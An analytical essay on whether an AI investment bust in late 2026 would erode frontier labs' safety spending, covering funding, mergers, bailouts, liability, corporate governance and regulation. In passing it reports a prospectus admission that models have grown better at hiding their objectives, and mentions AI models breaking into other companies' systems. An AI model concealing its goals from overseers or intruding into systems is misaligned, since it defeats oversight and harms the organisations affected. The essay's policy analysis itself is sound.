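Critics had questioned the motives for a slowdown before this delay. An article from The Conversation, which EconoTimes republished as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), responded to Amodei's first call for slower development in September. It argued that a coordinated pause would give "overstretched" labs a chance to recover some of the enormous sums they had spent, and could be a convenient excuse if models stopped improving. It also argued that expensive safety standards and chip export limits would hold back smaller and Chinese competitors, and that voluntary measures might delay stricter laws.

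A company that pauses training can use the chips to serve customers. Anthropic had more demand than it could meet, so its delay may have cost it less than an outsider would guess. A developer with weak sales would gain much less, because few customers would be waiting for the freed chips. It also wouldn't save much cash by delaying, since it has to pay for most of the chips anyway.

Neither METR's review of Anthropic nor outside benchmarks showed any slowdown, so the idea that a pause covers up a plateau fits the evidence poorly.

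People had already accused Anthropic of wanting rules to keep out competitors. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of using fear to capture its regulators. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and many of them distrust the industry. His argument makes capture seem less likely but doesn't rule it out. A company can sincerely want a rule and also profit from it. The delay itself, however, put no burden on any competitor.

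Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that the money at stake makes a real slowdown impossible. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Developers need better models to profit from that spending and to justify their valuations. However, investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for its delay. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though this is weak evidence because it covers one day's trading and the shares had been listed for less than two weeks.

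A pause forced by lack of money would probably come with cancelled chip orders, and it would end when the money came back, whether or not the safety work was finished. Anthropic's reported compute commitments were still growing in its last filing before the listing. It has tied the restart in January to its progress on safety, which it will judge itself.

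## Which developers survive a bust and who then funds safety research

A developer that cancels chip orders for lack of money may never return to the frontier. In a long bust, some developers would close, sell themselves or settle for smaller models, and the safety of frontier AI would depend on the rest. Funding for safety researchers outside the labs could also fall, because many of their donors hold shares in the same companies.

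### The internet start-ups

The Nasdaq lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. American venture capital investment in young, unlisted companies fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $22 billion in 2002. Too many companies had started at once. According to Datamation, the number of first financing rounds almost doubled between 1998 and 1999 and grew by another 44% in 2000.

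Even so, about half of the start-ups survived. David Kirsch of the University of Maryland collected their business plans to study failure. When his research assistants found a survival rate of 45%, he and his colleagues had them redo the work, according to Fox News' *The dotcom bust not as bad as you think*. CIO Index gives a five-year survival rate of 48% for a random sample of companies that sought venture capital in 1999. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) found in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* that internet companies survived at least as often as companies in other new industries.

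Raising money from investors did not make a start-up more likely to survive, according to Kirsch and Goldfarb at the Smith School of Business (2006). Investors often funded a strategy called "Get Big Fast", which meant winning customers at a loss before competitors could. Webvan, an online grocer, ordered about $1 billion worth of warehouses before it knew whether enough people would buy groceries online. It went bankrupt in July 2001 after spending roughly $800 million.

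strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* contrasts Webvan with FreshDirect, a grocer that kept to New York and improved its methods before expanding. The comparison flatters FreshDirect, which made its first deliveries in 2002 and so never had to get through the worst of the bust.

Amazon survived the dot-com bust, although "get big fast" had been one of its slogans. It borrowed about $670 million in February 2000, weeks before the Nasdaq peaked. Its shares then fell by more than 90%, but it had enough cash to last until its first quarterly profit at the end of 2001. eBay was already profitable and hardly needed investors. So a start-up could survive by spending little, by earning a profit, or by raising a lot of money at a lucky moment.

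### Careful firms or rich ones

The survivors that spent little were careful with money, but not necessarily about harm. An AI developer might save money by doing no safety research.

Thrift may also be less useful at the frontier. Half of the internet start-ups could survive partly because a small website costs little to run. An AI developer can also shrink, by building products on other companies' models, but it is then no longer a frontier developer. Developers that stay at the frontier have to commit billions of dollars in advance, much as Webvan did.

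Safety spending has little effect on which developers run out of money. At OpenAI, neither closing a large safety team nor delaying a model for six weeks would change how long its reserves last by more than about a week, not counting any customers lost to a rival. Survival in a bust therefore depends mostly on a developer's funding, revenue and compute bills, and the survivors keep whatever safety policies they have.

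xAI shows how badly this can turn out. It has almost no safety staff, but it belongs to SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. OpenAI, which employs more than half of the safety staff in Olson's count, was struggling to raise $20 billion. If OpenAI failed and xAI survived, all of those people would lose their employer, while xAI would still be training models.

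### Which AI developers would last

Google, Microsoft and Meta would almost certainly survive as companies, though they could give up on frontier models. Rich companies can take a long time to abandon a project. Meta lost more than $70 billion on virtual reality before cutting back in early 2026.

SpaceX is less protected from a bust than its size suggests. Its AI unit relies on large payments from Anthropic for computing power, and Anthropic can end the contract at short notice from 2027.

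Anthropic has enough cash to meet its commitments until 2030 if its revenue holds up, but it also needs other companies to keep building data centers. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at StoneX, told The Straits Times that a slowdown in building could slow Anthropic's development and therefore limit its revenue.

OpenAI's position is the most uncertain. The company told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, after $35 billion in 2026, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). If it starts 2027 at a run rate of $50 billion and grows at a constant percentage rate, its run rate would have to reach about $190 billion by December to meet that forecast. OpenAI also plans to borrow, but the main agencies have not rated its credit, which could make loans more expensive.

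Some investors have lost interest in OpenAI. *OpenAI-IPO auf wackligem Fundament?* (finanzen.at, 2026), relaying the Financial Times, cites an adviser to wealthy individuals who said that none of his clients wanted to take part in OpenAI's funding round, the first time this had happened with an AI lab. Two investors thought OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion.

But OpenAI also says it has 1.2 billion weekly users and almost 100 million paying ones. Webvan had nothing comparable to offer a buyer. If OpenAI ran out of money, another company or the government would probably step in before it closed.

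### Whether a bust would help China

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a crash would push American developers to downsize, raise prices and turn to defence contracts. Chinese developers could then win customers the American companies lose, especially in poorer countries. Chatham House considers China better insulated because its AI funding comes from the state as well as private investors, and because its developers have favoured smaller, cheaper open models. Customers who build Chinese models into their infrastructure would find it expensive to switch back, as many countries have found with Chinese telephone networks.

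Part of this argument looked weaker by December 2026. Chatham House assumed that language models were reaching a plateau, which would let cheaper followers catch up, but American models kept improving. OpenAI and Anthropic had also cut their prices instead of raising them, though they did so before the correction and might still raise them if money became scarce.

Chinese developers need investors too. Zhipu and MiniMax were both losing several times their revenue before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The state can replace only some of the money that investors provide. The national AI fund that China set up in 2025 had 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion, which is less than OpenAI loses in a quarter. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are in a stronger position because, like Google, they can pay for AI out of their other businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and has needed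 little outside money.

Chips are probably the tighter limit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the American ban on exporting advanced chips. A crash in the United States would not lift that ban by itself, but it would leave Nvidia with unsold chips and a strong reason to lobby for permission to sell them to China. The American government would also benefit from these sales, since a licensing rule from January 2026 gives it a share of the proceeds from some of them, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026). Chatham House thinks Washington might instead tighten its controls to protect a weakened industry. The effect of a bust on China's position therefore depends heavily on whether Washington loosens or tightens its controls on chip exports.

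If Chinese developers did gain ground, a bust would do less to ease competitive pressure, because American developers would have a smaller lead. More customers would also use open-weight models, whether or not those models had safeguards.

### Mergers

A larger company can absorb a developer without formally buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI lab, and paid it about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection then stopped building frontier models and turned to business software. Eight months before the deal, Inflection had promised the White House that it would test its models for dangerous capabilities. Little was lost because Microsoft had made the same promise, but another buyer might not have made the same commitments as the company it absorbs.

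Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but never publicly named its members. DeepMind later spent years asking for more independence, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned it down. A lab negotiating while short of cash would probably get weaker promises than DeepMind, which had other potential buyers.

In the race models, having fewer competitors usually reduces the danger, but a merged developer has more chips and researchers, so it may advance faster than either company did alone. It could adopt the stricter or the looser of the two companies' safety policies. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it approached Anthropic about a merger, which Dario Amodei declined. That deal would have put a safety-focused company in charge of a larger rival. In a bust, the buyer would more likely be whichever company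 had the most money.

Suppliers could also gain control gradually. If OpenAI could not pay for its compute, Oracle or Microsoft might accept shares instead. The number of developers would stay the same, but the new shareholder would want its data centers busy and might object to a long delay before a release.

A developer's bankruptcy could also leave its models with a company that has no safety team. The models remain usable after the developer fails, as fibre networks did after the telecommunications bust, and creditors will want to sell them to the highest bidder.

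### Government rescue

The American government already owns shares in 41 companies, CBS News reports in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, citing the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Most of the roughly $10 billion the government had committed by February 2026 went to the chip maker Intel. President Trump said in November that he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia too. Mint reports that Altman was said in July to have discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI and suggested that other labs contribute similar stakes to a public fund.

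If OpenAI gave the government free shares, it would raise no cash, but the government would have a reason to keep the company alive. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want this kind of insurance, partly because they are struggling to make a profit.

A rescue would keep a developer in the race when it might otherwise have dropped out. It would also relieve the shortage of cash that threatens safety budgets, so it could help or harm safety. A developer that expects a rescue has less reason to limit its spending.

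The government would have a financial stake in a company it regulates. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $62.5 billion, so a safety ruling that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost taxpayers more than $6 billion on paper. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares this to a referee who owns part of a team.

The rescue of General Motors is a useful test of the worry that governments regulate companies less strictly when they own them. The American government owned about 61% of the carmaker in 2010, when the road safety regulator decided not to investigate a fault that could switch off the engine and disable the airbags. General Motors recalled the cars only in 2014, after the government had sold its last shares, and later accepted that the fault had caused 124 deaths. But the regulator had also declined to investigate in 2007, before the rescue, so ownership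 can't be the whole explanation. British regulators also fined Royal Bank of Scotland in 2013, when the state owned most of it.

Some Democrats want to rule out a rescue. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* describes a draft House resolution against giving extra funds or exceptional regulatory support to companies facing collapse because of AI. The resolution might not stop the president, who has bought most of the government's stakes in companies without asking Congress.

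A government can also help the industry without spending anything. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call this a covert bailout in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. Their example is the White House's request in November that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. They are campaigning against the industry, and the White House presented the measure as an overdue update. Whatever the motive, lighter liability would help strong developers as well as failing ones, and all of them would pay less for accidents.

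### Donors who own AI shares

Safety researchers at universities and nonprofits could continue the work that a failing lab dropped, but in 2024 Benjamin Todd warned that their funding might shrink at the same time. Many donors to AI safety hold shares in AI companies, and other investments tend to fall when those shares do, so the donors' capital could halve. Todd also expected a crash to make people who had warned about AI look like alarmists, which would make new policies harder to pass.

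Todd thought a crash would be partly offset by slower progress in AI, which would probably accompany it and give safety researchers more time. Some donors hold AI shares so that they have more to give if AI advances quickly and the work is urgent, accepting that they will have less if it stalls. This strategy is called mission hedging.

That strategy works well in a technical slowdown. But in autumn 2026, share prices fell while models kept improving, so donors had less money when the need for safety research was growing.

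Critics replied to Todd that the donors should sell their shares, because people who profit from AI companies may be reluctant to support rules that would hurt them. Todd shared some of this concern, but he argued that donors without AI shares would miss perhaps 90% of the possible gains if AI transformed the economy, and that selling would not protect them from a general crash.

A fall in share prices can shrink donors' wealth, as it did in 2022. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value that year, which reduced the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder. He was the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety research.

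The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set up the FTX Future Fund that February, and by September the fund had committed about $160 million to various causes, including AI safety. The fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants in the same field for several weeks and then became more selective.

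Some groups also lost money they had already received. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, the full amount FTX's charities had given it in 2022. The bankruptcy estate also demanded information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety.

FTX is an extreme case because its money came from fraud, so grantees lost nearly all their funding from it at once and could be asked to return what was left. A fall in AI shares would shrink donors' wealth but would not make past grants reclaimable.

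### Pledges in 2026

By late 2026, AI companies and their staff had promised far more money than the FTX fund had. The table draws on WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* and UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

| Source of money | Amount | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion within a year, and $25 billion with no deadline | Health, the effects of AI on jobs and children, and "AI resilience" |
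| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion at $95 a share | First $200 million to study AI's effects on workers |
| Anthropic employees | About $23 billion | Charities they choose |
| Anthropic's matching donations | About $53 billion | The same charities |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not specified |

The founders' pledge may overlap with the employees' figures, so the rows should not be added together.

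Nobody has said how much of this will go to safety research. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation's resilience program covers model safety, young users and biological threats. In October, the foundation gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits for work such as local journalism and the arts. In 2024 it gave away a total of only $7.6 million, including $950,000 for safety research at the University of California, Berkeley. Anthropic's employees look like a more promising source of safety funding, since TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of their money would go to AI safety and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar.

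The money could also take time to arrive. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, KSL reports. The founders' promises are voluntary and revocable, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and the delay to the company's IPO makes those shares harder to turn into cash.

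The combined value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching donations depends on Anthropic's share price. It is $156 billion at $95 a share, but would be $136 billion at the IPO price of $83 and $197 billion at the roughly $120 the shares reached in early December. The $61 billion difference between the lowest and highest figures is more than seven times what Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has directed to all its causes since 2014.

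Even a severe fall could leave safety research with more money than before. If Anthropic's shares dropped to half of their IPO price, the donors' total would shrink to $68 billion. If they gave away 5% of that each year and a tenth of those donations went to AI safety, researchers would receive $340 million a year, about twice what the FTX fund had committed to all causes. Both percentages are guesses, but most of the Anthropic money is new, whereas Todd was describing donors who already supported the field and might have to cut back. The groups most at risk are those that hire now because they expect donations that later shrink.

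A bust would also let outside groups do more with each dollar, because they could hire researchers the labs had laid off and rent chips more cheaply. They would still need the labs to give them access to unreleased models.

The greater weakness is that much of the money depends on a few companies. Employing OpenAI's 200 or so safety staff at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, which the OpenAI Foundation could easily afford in 2026. If OpenAI failed, however, the foundation's main asset would be nearly worthless just when those people needed a new employer. Anthropic's donors could step in, but then researchers who are supposed to judge Anthropic would depend on its share price. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told KSL that effective altruists have learned not to rely too much on any one funder. AI safety groups will find that difficult if most of the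 new money comes from Anthropic.

### Public institutes

Government institutes depend on state budgets, which do not automatically fall when AI shares do. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, says it receives about £66 million a year. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for its American counterpart.

A recession could still lead to cuts, and a new government could close an institute even in good times. A rich country can afford these small sums in almost any year, so political interest probably matters more than tax revenue. Todd's point about alarmists applies here, since voters who hear that AI was a bubble may see little reason to pay for protection from it. The break-ins of 2026 make that less likely, because they gave governments a reason to test AI models that is unrelated to share prices.

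## What laws, liability and company governance keep in place when money is short

Governments can also require developers to fund safety work themselves, whatever the state of their finances. Most frontier AI laws so far require a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it, but let the developer decide how much to spend on safety.

### Fines and orders

The European Union's AI Act has the most demanding requirements. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. This work costs money, but the Act sets no minimum level of spending.

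California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly makes them publish information about their safety protocols and disclose breaches, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*

| Law | Who enforces it | Largest fine |
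|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

If OpenAI takes in $35 billion in 2026, as it told investors to expect, the largest European fine would be about $1.05 billion, or roughly nine days of its operating losses. The cap is based on revenue, so losses don't reduce it. The American fines are much smaller. If a new model brought in an extra $96 million a week, as in the earlier example of a six-week delay, that extra revenue would reach $1 million in under two hours.

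The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. This threat works even on a company too poor to pay a fine, because it badly needs the sales. However, the Commission might hesitate to bankrupt a developer whose models European businesses rely on.

A developer can cut safety work without breaking California's SB 53. It may rewrite its safety plan, for example to drop an expensive test, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, which would be most useful during layoffs.

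Having money does not guarantee that a company will comply with the law. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported in July 2026 that xAI's latest release might have violated SB 53. xAI's parent, SpaceX, had just completed its huge share sale, so xAI could have afforded to write a report.

From 2028, Illinois will also require audits. Even if an audit cost $20 million a year, which is a guess, OpenAI loses about that much every four hours, so a developer in financial trouble could easily keep paying for it. An auditor can catch a company that quietly stops following its plan, but is less useful when the company has adopted a weaker plan.

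These laws are also poorly suited to bankruptcy. SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, so a company that bought a failed developer's models from the developer's creditors but trained none itself might not be covered.

### Lawsuits against a company with little to lose

People harmed by a model can sue for damages, which gives its developer a reason to prevent harm. But a company cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzes how this limit affects the incentive to prevent harm.

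Suppose a $1 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. That would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, far more than the precaution costs. Suppose also that the law makes the developer pay for any disaster it causes, however careful it was. The precaution then saves the developer money only if the developer has more than $100 billion to lose. If it has $200 billion, the precaution lowers its expected damages by $2 billion, so it goes ahead. If a bust leaves it with $60 billion, the precaution lowers its expected damages by only $600 million, and the developer does better financially by taking the risk.

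Liability gives a poor company more reason to take precautions if courts make it pay only when it was careless. A developer that takes the precaution then owes no damages, rather than just halving its chance of owing them. If it has $60 billion at stake, avoiding a 2% chance of losing everything is worth $1.2 billion, which is now enough to justify the precaution. The amount at stake needed to break even falls to $50 billion. However, this works only if a court can tell what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months.

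Both rules weaken as a developer approaches insolvency, and neither addresses the part of any harm that exceeds even a healthy company's assets. Lawsuits therefore protect spending on ordinary product safety better than spending on catastrophic risk. Some plaintiffs are trying to change this before a catastrophe happens. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

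A company that cannot pay for the whole harm it might cause has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. A government could require developers to carry insurance, a remedy Shavell considered, so that victims get paid even if the company fails. An insurer that checked its customers' precautions would also charge careless developers more. But Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to insure a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reports.

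Another option is to collect the money in advance. American law requires coal companies to guarantee the cost of restoring the land before they start a surface mine. Regulators let some of the largest companies back this guarantee with only their own finances. Three of these, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. An AI developer's guarantee would likewise be worth little unless the money came from outside the company. No deposit could cover a catastrophe, but a modest one could pay for guarding a bankrupt developer's models until somebody responsible took them over.

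### Directors, trustees and founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' profits. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, defines its public benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports Anthropic's warning that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

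Public benefit corporation status allows directors to spend money on safety but barely requires them to. Delaware law gives them wide discretion over how to balance safety against profit, and only shareholders can sue them over that balance. Shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of an unlisted company's shares, but $2 million worth is enough once the company lists. At Anthropic's IPO price, 2% would have been about $22 billion, so the listing made it far easier for a small group of safety-minded investors to bring a case, though not to win it. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

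The way Anthropic divides votes gives it stronger protection against its investors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Public shareholders therefore could not close the safety team even if they all voted to.

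The founders' control has limits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. If the founders disagreed about how to survive a bust, investors could end up making the decision. The founders also lose their special share once fewer than three of the seven have remained for 90 days.

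The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, though the directors it elects could. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

Shareholders can also remove the trust's power. To protect investors, its designers let a supermajority of shareholders override the trustees, and the required majority rises over time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the exact terms are unknown because the trust agreement is not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's safety budget therefore depends heavily on what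 its founders want, and on whether employees who hold shares still agree with them after the share price has fallen.

Critics usually say such trustees give in when the company needs money. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, add that trustees can also go too far in protecting the company's mission. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker owned by Unilever, tried to end its sales in Israel in 2021. Unilever responded by giving the Israeli licensee the right to sell the ice cream there permanently. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he returned within days, and all but one of those directors left the board. In both cases, the directors set back the mission they were trying to protect, judged by their own standards.

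OpenAI's directors now answer to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints them. Under October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the directors must put the company's mission before profit in decisions about safety and security. A safety committee can stop the release of a model. The agreements are probably the strongest of the governance constraints, because the officials who can enforce them own no shares and do not need OpenAI to do well. But the parties can renegotiate them. A critic told Fortune (2026) in June that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. OpenAI has since postponed its listing and accepted a lower valuation, though nobody has publicly blamed the agreements.

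None of these arrangements supplies cash. A company that is running out of money needs new investors, who can refuse to invest unless the company changes its rules. In late 2026, after its listing, Anthropic could turn such investors away, but OpenAI was in a weaker position.

### What a stock market listing adds

A listed company must tell investors about anything likely to affect the value of their shares, and investors can sue if it misleads them. As a result, Anthropic's prospectus contained some unusually frank warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company admitted its models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. But securities law does not require companies to report safety spending separately, so investors could miss a cut unless it was large enough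 to affect the business.

Listing also lets Anthropic's employees see every day what their shares are worth, and a falling price makes their pay worth less. If employees start to leave, managers may have to choose between the safety budget and raises for engineers. Shareholders can therefore put pressure on the company by selling their shares, even though they cannot outvote its founders.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise was easy to make just after a record IPO. The directors are best placed to hold him to it. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee had two members at the time of the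 filing, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

### Promises a company can take back

In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe in time. It dropped the pledge in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

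Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that a company could not achieve some of the safeguards in its old policy alone, such as protecting a model from theft by a foreign government. Critics replied that a promise is worth little if the company drops it when keeping it becomes expensive. Chris Painter of METR worried that without a fixed stopping point, the danger could grow gradually without ever causing alarm.

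The effect of the new condition would depend on the kind of bust. If rivals ran out of money and Anthropic did not, its lead would grow and it would lose its main excuse for not pausing. If Anthropic fell behind, the policy would let it keep going just when it was most tempted to take risks.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Evaluators need staff time, some computing power and access to unreleased models, none of which costs much. But the company decides what they may see. Anthropic had already removed the way it divides its compute from the scope of METR's review, and a developer cutting its safety work would have more reason to withhold information.

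The White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. A company short of cash could comply fully and still halve its safety research, because the accord mostly deals with oversight and sets no minimum amount of safety work.

### Whether a bust makes new laws easier

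Some campaigners for stricter rules hope for a crash. They expect AI companies to lose money for lobbying and executives to lose influence, leaving a short period in which artists, workers and safety groups could push through limits together. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, supported preparing plans for a bust in a discussion hosted by Hendrix (2025), in *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*

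Another guest, the economist Ryan Cummings, expected the Trump administration to respond to a crash by trying to raise share prices again. The journalist Brian Merchant thought the government might support OpenAI outright. A government that wants investors to come back is unlikely to impose new costs on the companies they invest in.

The public might also stop listening to warnings about AI, as Todd expected. In 2024, Piper predicted something similar if superintelligence did not arrive within a few years. She thought people would be wrong to stop worrying, since a delay only gives society more time to prepare.

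The elections of November 2026, held about a month into the correction, offer an early test. Voters were still worried, and two-thirds of them thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But Piper was writing about a technical disappointment, and in 2026 the models were still improving and had recently broken into other companies' systems. The poll is therefore weak evidence of what voters would think if progress stalled.

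AI companies lost influence even though they had plenty of money. Leading the Future, a group that campaigns for light regulation, had $140 million in commitments and reported spending at least $54 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to the group after OpenAI employees protested. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found the two largest AI campaign networks cut back sharply after the primaries, once it was clear how unpopular data centers and AI had become.

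Supporters of stricter rules spent even more. Public First put more than $63 million into the elections, and Anthropic had given $40 million to an affiliated group. A bust would therefore also take money from the campaign for regulation, an effect missing from the hopeful argument.

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won, compared with at least 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so the figures do not show which side persuaded more voters.

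Voters were clearest about data centers, supporting restrictions or rejecting new projects in 44 of 45 local votes with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Restricting data centers does not make developers spend anything on safety, and it might raise the value of the chips that safety researchers use.

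Amodei argues that only law can secure compliance. Anthropic's record supports him, since the company gave up its pause pledge because of competition. Mowshowitz also reads its prospectus as treating a slowdown as something the whole industry must do together, although Anthropic postponed a training run on its own a month later. A law would matter most for a developer close to bankruptcy, which has the strongest reason to stay out of a voluntary agreement. But xAI's possible violation suggests that a law with a $1 million fine may not be enough.

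A strong federal law looked unlikely before 2029. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, which he thinks is achievable. But Trump opposes binding AI rules, and to override a veto they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

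Wiblin therefore suggests starting with measures that both parties might support, such as protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents to Congress and requiring them to secure their models against theft. Congress could also attach money for a federal AI regulator to a defence or budget bill, which a president finds hard to veto. Of these measures, the security requirement would most directly force a developer to keep spending in a bust.

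Congress can also hold hearings without the president's consent. Wiblin wants executives to state under oath which models they are training and how much computing power they use. If members also asked every year how much of that computing power goes to safety, a company that cut its safety work during a bust would have to admit it or risk prosecution for lying.
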